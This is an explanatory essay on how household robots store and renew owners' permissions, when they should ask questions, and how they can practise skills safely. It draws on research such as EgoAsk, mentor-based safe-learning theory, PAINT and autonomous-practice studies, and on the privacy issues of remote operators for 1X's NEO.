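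### How EgoAsk stores an answer

To reuse an answer correctly, the robot has to store the answer's limits. EgoAsk, the smart-glasses system that Hu and colleagues tested on people tidying a simulated home, uses a language model to turn each answer into a structured statement about a particular person and object. If someone says "I only use this cup for water", the system links that person, that cup and water, and keeps the word "only". It also stores where the statement came from and when. It asks again if the answer was unclear, merges duplicates, and changes an earlier statement when the person explicitly corrects it.

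Before asking anything new, EgoAsk checks what it has already stored. If an earlier answer settles only part of a question, it keeps the rest as a gap. If someone recently skipped or declined a question, it puts that question off. One kind of gap is whether other people may use an object, which is close to a permission. Most of what it stores is about habits, though, and a designer should keep habits separate from permissions, because the fact that Rosa drinks her tea from the blue mug doesn't mean the robot may wash it.

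EgoAsk recognises objects by comparing images from the glasses with stored ones. If Ana and Rosa owned identical carafes, such a system could attach Ana's permission to Rosa's carafe. A coloured sticker under one of them would be a cheap fix. Hu and colleagues measured the burden of teaching in sessions of about an hour, so their study doesn't show how often a stored answer would mislead a robot months later.

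### Expiry, withdrawal and a readable record

Because EgoAsk stores the time of each answer, a designer could make answers expire, but short expiry periods would add many questions. If the household has 40 standing permissions and each lasts 30 days, renewing them takes 1.3 questions a day, a third of a daily budget of four. If each lasts 90 days, it takes one question every two or three days. The robot could renew permission for cushions automatically as long as nobody complains, but it should ask again about anything that could injure someone. A permission it hasn't used for months can lapse without a question, since nobody seems to need it.

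It is often better for an earlier answer to expire after a relevant event than on a set date. The risk to the carafe changes when the robot gets a new gripper or Ana replaces the kitchen carpet with tiles, not simply because thirty days have passed.

Withdrawing permission should take less effort than giving it. If Ana says "Don't carry that any more", the robot should set the carafe down safely, assume the broadest reasonable meaning, and ask later whether she meant this carafe or all glassware. It also has to cancel whatever it inferred from the old answer. If it began carrying vases because Ana had allowed the carafe, it should stop carrying vases too, so it needs to record that one permission came from the other.

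A household can correct these permissions only if it can read them. A useful entry might be: "Ana, 3 October. Carry the glass carafe, cold contents only, table to kitchen, Mia not within reach. Used 14 times. Ends 1 January." Rosa should be able to find every entry about her belongings without reading all of Ana's. The robot should label inferred permissions as inferred and list the answers it based them on, so that Rosa can see why it thinks it may touch her vase.

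### When a safe answer carries over

Whether questions can become rare without an accident depends on how far a safe answer carries over to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues make this precise with an assumption they call local generalization. Suppose the robot is in situation x and repeats what its mentor, the person it can ask, chose in an earlier situation x′. Compared with the mentor's own choice in x, this raises the chance of catastrophe by at most

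L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, so a broken carafe counts.

For example, suppose the robot must choose between carrying the carafe with one hand and with two, and only how full it is, from 0 to 1, matters. Ana has told the robot that one hand is fine at 0.20. If L is 0.5, using that answer at 0.22 adds at most 1 percentage point of risk, but using it at 0.90 could add 35. The robot can therefore reuse her answer for a slightly fuller carafe, but it has to ask about a nearly full one.

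Most theories of learning require only that the average loss per decision shrinks. By that standard, a robot could keep breaking things for ever, as long as it broke them less and less often. Plaut and colleagues require the total risk the robot adds over its whole working life, compared with the mentor, to approach zero as that life gets longer.

Local generalization alone isn't enough. The paper's first theorem is that, in general, a learner either asks constantly or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the learner knows L and all the situations in advance.

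To see why, suppose the range from empty to full is divided into 100 bands. The robot should use one hand in some bands and two in others, with no pattern, so an answer about one band doesn't help it predict the next. The wrong choice adds a risk that rises from zero at the edge of a band to 0.5% in the middle, which is consistent with an L of 1. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 decisions, or 20 a day for about 16 months, and asks about only ten of the bands. It has to guess in about 9,000 decisions and guesses wrong about 4,500 times, adding an average risk of 0.25% each time. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 80,000.

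With a real carafe, people's answers usually follow a rule, so the second main theorem assumes that the mentor's choices come from a family of rules that isn't too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family could produce every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "one hand up to some level, two hands above it" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule requires two hands at one level and one hand at a higher level. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too tightly, both the added risk and the ask rate tend to zero. The same result holds even if the situations arrive in the worst possible order, provided that a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite.

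### Irreversible changes

In that first model, the robot only has to avoid catastrophe, which it could often do by leaving everything alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a sequel by Plaut and other colleagues, also requires the robot to be useful. Each action now affects which situations come next, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the world. A catastrophe here is an error that ruins everything afterwards.

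The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low, and the learner cannot tell which is which. Without a mentor or some other assumption, no method can guarantee a good result. The comparison with the mentor is also stricter than in much earlier work. A robot that broke the carafe and then swept up the glass perfectly would look faultless if judged only on what it did after the break. In the sequel, the mentor and the robot start from the same situation and each faces the consequences of its own actions, so the robot is still worse off for having broken the carafe.

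The sequel proves that, under similar conditions on the mentor's rules and the situations, the robot's average shortfall in reward and its ask rate both tend to zero. The robot learns a general rule from the answers so far and uses it to propose an action. It then looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks if that situation is too far away. Suppose it proposes one hand at 0.50, and Ana has said "one hand" at 0.20 and "two hands" at 0.49. The robot asks, because the answer at 0.20 is too far away and the closer one at 0.49 doesn't support the proposal.

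It also asks at random in familiar situations, which corrects the general rule when the rule no longer matches what the mentor would do. A household robot that relied on inferred permissions would need the same occasional check.

The ask rate can fall extremely slowly. If n is the number of features that describe a situation and T is the number of decisions, the robot asks at random with probability

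T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

With 10,000 decisions and one feature, such as how full the carafe is, the ask rate works out to 10%. With ten features it is 66%, and reducing it to 10% would take 10²² decisions. The paper acknowledges that its method isn't ready for practical use and that the ask rate barely falls when there are many features. Starting with a set of earlier examples, which a manufacturer could supply, could help considerably. A robot that remembers corrections, as R2-VLA does, also asks less over time, but its threshold must be tested again after each update.

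### A pessimistic robot with a mentor

The learner in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) does not need to measure distances between situations. It keeps a list of possible descriptions of how the world works, called world-models, and assigns each a probability. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least β, say 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It asks the mentor when it estimates that the mentor might beat that worst case by a randomly chosen margin, or when every plan has a worst case of zero.

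Here a catastrophe can be any event that has never happened before, and designers don't have to describe it in advance. Suppose the robot has never carried hot tea past Mia, and it is considering two world-models. One matches the true world, and the other matches it until the first time the robot carries hot tea past her, after which nothing has any value. The robot's experience so far fits both equally well. As long as the second model is among those it considers, the robot won't be the first to try carrying hot tea past her.

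The main safety theorem limits the chance that the robot ever causes such an event for the first time through an action the mentor didn't choose. That chance is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability the robot initially assigned to the gloomy model. If that probability was 1% and β is 99.99%, the limit is 1%.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking tends to zero. The predictions of the models it still considers plausible converge on the results of its own plans, so it has less to gain from asking. These results require that the learner include the true world and the mentor's way of choosing among the possibilities it considers from the start, and that rewards stay above some small minimum.

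The theorem gives no timetable, and Cohen and Hutter explain that no bound on a learner's total shortfall is possible in a completely general world, because the world may contain traps. They also can't run the full method on a realistic set of world-models, so designers can use it as a guide but can't install it. The robot may also ask fewer questions because it has become timid. For example, it could stop asking about Mia because it always walks round the other side of the table.

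### Whether a home meets the conditions

Neither theory requires the mentor to be perfect, but rare errors add up. If Ana breaks a carafe once in every 1,000 lifts on average, a robot that matches her has a 63% chance of breaking at least one in its first 1,000 lifts.

Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy. Ana may approve something at ten at night that she would have refused at breakfast, and Ben may give a different answer from either of hers. The robot could treat the hour and the person as features of the situation, but it would then have to ask more questions to cover all the combinations. Cohen and Hutter's theory allows the mentor to choose at random, but once the robot has carried hot tea past Mia because Ana carelessly said yes, the event has a precedent and the theorem no longer prevents a repeat.

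When nobody can answer, the robot can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but starts with a policy that works in familiar situations. It can abstain for a reward of zero, or act and risk an unlimited loss. It can learn cautiously when some situations are close to familiar ones. If every situation is far from what it knows, it has no safe way to find out what works, and no method can make its average shortfall shrink to zero. A robot alone in the house all day can therefore keep clearing familiar plates, but it can't learn to handle its first glass carafe through caution alone.

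Similarity is the hardest condition to meet. The sequel's robot needs an exact distance to the nearest earlier situation, which the paper compares to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs and calls a major open problem. A small physical difference can matter a great deal. In the paper's example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray normally mean a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. In the kitchen, a carafe of cold tea and one of hot tea look almost identical to a camera. The scores that Keller and colleagues tested barely distinguished dangerous starts from safe ones within a familiar task, so a robot that relied on them would stop asking too early.

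### Why a baby or a house move should bring questions back

Suppose Ana and Ben have a baby. For two years, Ana has told the robot it may leave mugs of tea on the low table. Every one of those answers was right when she gave it, because nobody in the home was crawling yet.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls a response "saferous" if it is "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is some condition that held throughout training. Every example of a safe response from training is an equally good example of a saferous one, so more examples can't show which kind a system has learned. If the household approved another thousand mugs before the baby could reach the table, those approvals would be no evidence about what happens once the baby can.

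Cohen and Hutter also note that in a changing environment, an action the mentor once took in a given situation may no longer be safe. Their learner can consider worlds that change, but only if its models include the right kind of change. A robot that measures the distance between situations will ask again after the baby arrives if its description of a situation includes who lives in the home, because every situation is then far from the ones it has answers for. Otherwise, the low table looks the same as it did last week, and the robot puts the mug down without asking.

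A manufacturer shouldn't rely on the robot to detect a change in the household. Ana could tell it that one is coming, and it could list the permissions that depend on who is present, on heat or on small objects. Before the baby comes home, while the parents still have time for questions, the robot should suspend these permissions until someone renews them. If the change affects 15 of 40 permissions, renewing them at four a day takes four days. The parents would have to do this again when the baby starts to crawl, because rules made for a newborn in a cot don't suit a child who can pull on a tablecloth.

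After a house move, Rosa still owns her letters and the robot still knows how to grip the carafe, but its permissions for routes, shelves and surfaces depended on the old rooms. It might have had permission to carry glass across a carpeted hall, for example, but the new hall may have a stone floor and a step. Almost every place is unfamiliar in the first days, so the robot should attempt fewer tasks and ask more often, starting with questions about the routes it needs most.

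Some changes are temporary. If a friend brings a toddler to visit, the robot can stop leaving hot drinks on low tables until the toddler goes home, then resume without asking Ana again.

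## Should the robot practise unattended or ask live?

Stored answers let the robot skip questions about things it already does well, but they don't make it better at lifting glass. It needs practice to improve, and that takes many attempts. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that made 456 attempts at eight tabletop tasks in six hours. A household robot that asked before every attempt, and could ask only four questions a day, would need 114 days to make as many attempts and would have no questions left for anything else.

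The robot could learn to carry the carafe in four ways. It could ask Ana before each attempt and try it with her there. It could practise unattended, by trial and error in an empty room, with nobody to supervise it or answer its questions, under rules she agreed to in advance. A remote operator could guide its arms. Or it could learn in a simulation or at the manufacturer's site.

| | Interruptions | Accidents nobody can stop | Privacy | Learning speed | Who bears the risk |
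|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before each live attempt | One per attempt | Fewest, if the person watches | No outsider sees the home | Slow, because people accept few questions | People and belongings nearby |
| Practising in an empty room | One to agree the rules, then calls to put things back | Most, because nobody is there | No outsider, if recordings stay in the home | Fast until an object gets stuck | The household's room and objects |
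| Remote operator | One to schedule and admit the operator | The operator can stop the arm but can't catch what falls | A stranger sees the home | The chore gets done at once, but learning takes dozens of examples | The household's belongings |
| Simulation or manufacturer's site | None | None in the home | No outsider, unless the simulation copies the home | Fastest, if the skill carries over | The manufacturer, until the first real attempt |

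Robots practising in an empty room keep needing someone to come in, so unattended practice can still interrupt a household that is tired of answering questions.

### Putting things back

After each attempt, something has to put the objects back so the robot can try again. In a laboratory, a person usually does this reset. Fang and colleagues avoided most resets by choosing tasks that undo each other. Their robot put a cube in a bowl or took it out, stacked two cubes or unstacked them, opened or closed a drawer, and hung a mug on a stand or took it off.

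A model that processes images and text identified which tasks were possible with what was on the table and picked one, favouring those the robot had recently failed at most often. After each attempt, it compared before and after photos to judge whether the robot had succeeded. A small network learned from these results to correct the movements of a vision-language-action model (VLA), which stayed unchanged. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%.

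In the six-hour run, a person still had to rearrange the objects 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The reasons were an object landing in an awkward position (21 times), two objects being hard to separate (seven times), and an object being out of reach (twice). The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In an empty home, practice would have stopped at the first of these problems. With two sessions a day averaging 12 minutes each, a household robot would still complete six hours of practice in 15 days, far sooner than if it asked each time.

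The robot also has to reset itself. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a small arm that moved a cube onto a tray and back. The software for placing the cube worked when they ran it alone but failed all five times during continuous practice, because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped. Every demonstration had begun from the same resting position, so returning the arm there between attempts solved the problem.

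Disorder can build up even if no single attempt goes badly wrong. In *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without a fresh start each time, the success rate peaked just after each reset and then declined. Training the robot to do its own resets didn't fully solve this, because while learning to reset, it could get into a state it couldn't recover from. As the number of resets grew, only the methods that reset every unrecoverable scene kept improving.

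Designers can prepare for common failures. Telrandhe and Sharma added 25 demonstrations of retrieving the cube, starting from failed attempts. Retrieval succeeded in 30 of 32 tries in later sessions, up from three of six in the first, although they had changed other things too. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write reset routines that check for failure and try again. One routine finds a graphics card in a computer, pulls it out and carries it back to a parking position. A household robot could use a similar routine to stand a fallen jug upright, but not to retrieve one from behind the fridge.

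### When to call someone in

A robot that calls for help after a few failures in a row may interrupt people for nothing. Telrandhe and Sharma compared a robot that kept trying as long as the cube was within reach with one that called for help after two consecutive failures. In 51 minutes of robot time, the robot that kept trying spent 27% of its movement time on failed attempts, while the one that called for help spent 36%. The robot that called for help also needed about twice as many interventions per success.

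Those differences could be due to chance, but the limit was unlikely to help because a failure was no sign that the robot was stuck. In the records, the attempt after a failure to place the cube succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as the overall rate of 28 out of 47. Most of the extra human time came from cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which would have needed a person under either rule.

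The researchers propose scoring each attempt by what the robot gains from it, minus weighted amounts for robot time, joint movement and calls for help. When they replayed the recorded sessions with a simplified version of this rule, it produced no calls for help at the ten points where a failure made one an option. They haven't yet run it on the arm. Their software also didn't learn during the sessions, so the study measures what practice requires of people and machines, but not what the robot would learn from it.

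### Xie's robot and the states it can't undo

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, an early method for the more serious case, in which the robot reaches an irreversible state. PAINT trains a robot to avoid such states and to call someone when it judges it is in one.

To make the robot avoid them, the method changes the reward it learns from. Let R be the lowest reward the task can give. Once the robot enters an irreversible state, it gets R − ε at every step from then on, where ε is a small extra penalty. If γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, the total is

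(R − ε) / (1 − γ).

If R is 0, ε is 1 and γ is 0.99, the value is −100, which is lower than the value of any action that keeps the robot out of trouble.

The robot first has to learn from a person which states are irreversible. Once the robot enters one, it stays stuck, so the person only has to find the moment in a recording when that happened. They can judge the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains that moment, and so on. About ten answers are enough to label 1,000 moments. From these labels, the robot learns to estimate whether it can still recover, and it calls for help when the estimate drops below one half.

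Over 3 million steps of simulated training, the robot needed 80 resets in a task with a mug on a table and 124 in one where it had to insert a peg into a hole. That was up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed, and the robot called for resets less often as training went on. At the speed of Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, 3 million steps would take about 50 hours, so a person would have to come in every 24 to 38 minutes on average.

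Each visit also involved answering questions. The method needed about 1,000 labels for the mug and 2,100 for the peg, or 13 to 17 per reset. Ana could answer the questions for each reset in the same visit, but that would take longer than picking up the mug.

PAINT doesn't protect the carafe, because the robot learns which states are irreversible by getting into them, and it calls someone only once it is already in one. That works for a mug that has fallen out of the robot's reach, which a person can put back in seconds, but nobody can restore a smashed carafe. In one test, the robot also learned better when it moved at random after judging itself stuck, because it saw more states of that kind, but a robot standing among broken glass should keep still.

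All of these tests were simulations, and Xie and colleagues hope that others will try the method on real robots. They also warn that if trouble first appears late in training, the robot may fail to recognise it and call for help much too late.

### What robots have practised in real homes

The closest result from real homes involved human help during training. *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, its own attempts, and corrections from experts who took over the controls when needed. It reports that the model can fold laundry in real homes. Folding a shirt badly is also about the safest mistake a household robot can make, since the robot can shake the shirt out and start again.

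There seems to be no published study of a robot practising unattended in a home where people live. Fang and colleagues worked at a laboratory table with a fixed set of objects, and say their approach may not extend to tasks whose results don't lead naturally to another useful attempt. Their method suits carrying a jug to the sink and back, but not pouring out the tea. They also started with a vision-language-action model that could already do each task some of the time, after 50 demonstrations of each. A robot that can't yet hold a carafe would need demonstrations first.

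### Learning somewhere else

A simulator can reset a carafe instantly, and nobody has to clean up when the robot breaks it. *RESET* (2026) describes a system that builds a simulated copy of a scene from one real demonstration, lets a robot improve its program there and then runs the program on real robots. It covered four robots and eight tasks, and three of the robots had no demonstration of their own. Telrandhe and Sharma cite another project, OmniReset, which used simulated resets to start attempts from as many different positions as possible. Its robots then worked in the real world without further training.

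Wet glass may slip more easily in Ana's kitchen than in the simulator. To simulate her kitchen, the manufacturer would also have to ask for pictures of it. At its own site, the manufacturer can use real glass, have staff clear up and pay for whatever breaks. The robot should do most of its learning this way before it arrives. The rest is adjusting to Ana's table, her shelf and the shape of her jugs, which it can only do in her home.

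### A stranger at the controls

1X sells remote guidance for unfamiliar chores as part of its robot. According to 1X's *NEO* product page, the owner schedules each session with a company expert, and the robot learns from it while the chore gets done. Owners can also steer the robot themselves from anywhere with an app and a virtual-reality headset. Light rings at the robot's ears show its status.

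Smartmania reports that the owner also has to approve the expert's connection, by voice or on the phone. The rings change colour while someone is connected. The company promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can bar the robot from rooms such as the bedroom or bathroom.

With such a service, the robot sends "How should I hold this?" to an employee in the United States instead of interrupting Ana's call. But Ana now has to decide whether a stranger may look round her kitchen. This could come up often, since BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone.

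The safeguards cover only part of what the operator can see. Smartmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the dishes in the sink or the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. If the letters are Rosa's, Ana's approval isn't enough, as with other decisions in a shared home. The cleaner won't know what a change in the colour of the lights means unless someone has explained it to her. The robot has four microphones, so when it asks for permission it should also say whether the operator can hear the room.

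Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post that a security breach is always a risk. The Robot Report argues that privacy concerns remain even with vetted operators and encrypted data, and that 1X needs to be upfront about when a person is in control.

The robot should ask separately whether the operator may watch and whether the recording may be kept, because Ana could agree to the first and refuse the second. In answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that it uses data from household tasks to improve its robots, doesn't sell the data and lets owners opt out. Børnich told reporters that the more data people give up, the better the robot can work, so Ana may feel some pressure to agree to both.

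An operator doesn't remove the physical risk. In an early press trial with an operator in control, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the robot can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things even with an operator's help, so Ana would still have to carry a carafe of hot tea herself.

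One guided session is also unlikely to teach the robot much. *Pixel* (2026), which describes a robot that learns household tasks, used 288 remotely controlled demonstrations of clearing up toys and 141 of tidying a pillow. It also used demonstrations by people without the robot. If an operator guided five lifts per visit, even the 50 demonstrations that Fang and colleagues used for each task would take ten visits.

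Keeping the demonstrations close together may help. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm succeeded in 10 of 10 trials after 43 demonstrations in a small marked area, but in only 8 of 20 after 51 demonstrations over a wider one. Ten guided lifts from the same side of Ana's table might be more useful than ten in different rooms. But the arm's success rate fell to 60% once it practised continuously, so a perfect score in separate trials doesn't prove that a skill is reliable.

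### What people think of a robot that wanders off

A robot that practises between chores while people are watching could seem worse at its job. In *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020) showed videos to 264 people in three online surveys. In each video, someone at a table asked a small wheeled robot to look in a specific box and report what was inside. In some versions, the robot also looked in a box nobody had asked about.

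People took the robot's detour to look in an extra box as a sign of curiosity, but they also rated the robot less competent, more intrusive and less likeable. The distance to the extra box made no clear difference, nor did whether the robot looked in it before or after the right one. The robot seemed somewhat more competent if the extra box turned out to be the one the person needed next.

In the third survey, with 120 people, the robot sometimes explained itself. These are the average ratings from 1 to 5.

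| What the robot did | Competence | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Looked only in the right box | 4.36 | 2.80 |
| Looked in another box and didn't mention it | 3.42 | 3.98 |
| Reported what was in the other box | 3.53 | 4.10 |
| Reported it and said it had been curious | 3.58 | 4.42 |
| Reported it and said it thought this would be useful to know | 3.76 | 4.23 |

The explanation about usefulness restored about a third of the competence rating that the robot had lost by taking the detour. Reporting only what was in the box made no clear difference. Some viewers who saw the detour without an explanation wondered whether the robot was describing the right box. Similar confusion could arise at home, where Ana may think the robot is broken if she sees it lift a jug three times and put it back.

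The participants watched a stranger's robot do an office job in which nothing could break, so their ratings are weak evidence of how Ana would feel after months with her own robot. Walker and colleagues suggest that people might accept exploration more readily during a robot's free time, but they didn't test this. For now, the results support practising out of sight and telling people what the practice was for.

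### A permission to practise with the carafe

Permission to practise is standing permission for actions the robot expects to get wrong some of the time, so its limits have to make failure harmless. Ana could agree to these limits.

| Term | What Ana agrees to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A plastic jug the size of the carafe, with dry beads inside, 1 kg in all | A drop breaks nothing and wets nothing. |
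| Room | The utility room, with the door closed, on a mat with a raised edge | The jug stays within reach, and nobody walks past. |
| Hours | Two half-hours on weekdays, while an adult is at home | Someone can deal with an emergency, but doesn't have to watch. |
| Force | A grip of at most 15 newtons on each side | The robot can't learn to hold on by squeezing harder than glass can take. |
| Stopping | When anyone enters, the jug leaves the mat or the robot reaches the force limit | The robot doesn't try to rescue a session that has gone wrong. |
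| Report | A short message each evening, with photos of any damage | Ana can check the practice without supervising it. |

*Pixel* offers a precedent for using beads, a task in which a robot pours them instead of a drink from one wine glass into another. But beads don't slosh as water does, so a household robot that practised with them would still have to learn to pour from a full carafe later.

The force limit needs a calculation that Ana shouldn't have to make. To hold an object between two fingers, each side must press with a force of at least

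mg / 2μ,

where m is the object's mass, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ measures how well the surface grips. For a 1 kg jug with a μ of 0.4, that is about 12 newtons, which is within the limit. If water halves μ, the robot needs 25 newtons and would have to stop. It would then have learned to ask for a dry cloth instead of squeezing. The 15 newtons are invented, and a manufacturer would have to set the figure by testing real glass. NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, according to Vargas, so hardware for such a limit exists.

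Having an adult at home while the robot practises is a compromise. If everyone were out, the robot couldn't hurt anybody, but a leak or a fire would go unnoticed. If the robot called Ana whenever the jug got stuck, she could be getting up every 12 minutes, so it should end the session instead and leave the jug until the evening. It shouldn't stop just because it has failed twice, since two failures meant little in Telrandhe and Sharma's sessions. When it does stop, it should put the jug down if it can, move its arms away from the shelves and stay still.

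The robot might report: "From 11:00 to 11:14 I practised lifting the jug so that I can carry the carafe. Of 18 lifts, 15 worked. I stopped because the jug rolled off the mat. I saw no damage." It can produce most of this from the records it already needs for learning. Fang and colleagues tested five models on 100 pairs of before-and-after photos, and the models judged success correctly for 95% to 100% of the pairs. But a photo of the mat won't show a dent in the door behind the robot, so Ana should look round the room now and then.

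The permission should also settle who pays for damage. Ana has accepted that the robot will drop a plastic jug in a closed room. If the robot keeps to the terms and still pulls down a shelf, the fault lies with the manufacturer's software or recommended limits, and it would be fair for the manufacturer to pay.

Practising with the jug gives the robot better evidence about the risk of lifting the carafe, but not permission to lift it. With the figures used earlier for the carafe, asking is better than acting if the risk of a bad lift is above 1.3%. After 20 lifts without a drop, the true risk could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The robot would need about 225 lifts in a row without a drop to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1.3%. At the pace of Fang and colleagues' robot, that would take three hours, or 15 sessions of 12 minutes. Even then, the result would apply only to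 the plastic jug. The robot should make its first lifts of real glass with Ana watching and the carafe empty, after asking: "May I try the glass carafe? I have carried the plastic jug 225 times without dropping it."

### When it is better to ask live

Practice improves only the robot's skill. If the robot doesn't know whose carafe it is or where the carafe should go, it should ask before it practises, because otherwise it may spend two weeks learning a job that nobody wants done.

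Some actions involve a person's body, so the robot can't rehearse them fully in an empty room. It could practise lifting a weighted dummy at the manufacturer's site, but when it first helps Rosa out of her chair, it needs to ask whether her shoulder hurts that day. She has to be able to answer, and to stop the robot at any moment.

Some jobs also can't be practised without using up or risking something. A cracked egg can't be made whole again, and the household may have only one copy of an old photograph that needs to come out of its frame. When a loss can't be undone, the robot has reason to ask first or leave the job to a person, especially if no cheap substitute behaves like the real thing. It should not practise with heat or gas unattended, because a small mistake can grow before anyone notices.

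For rare jobs, practice takes more of people's time than it saves. To let the robot practise, Ana has to find a jug, clear the utility room, agree to the terms and read the reports. If that is as much trouble for her as answering ten questions, practice is worthwhile only for a skill the robot would otherwise have asked about more than ten times. The carafe is on the table every day, so practising for it may be worthwhile. If a friend brings a tall vase of flowers, the robot can ask Ana once, or let her carry it.
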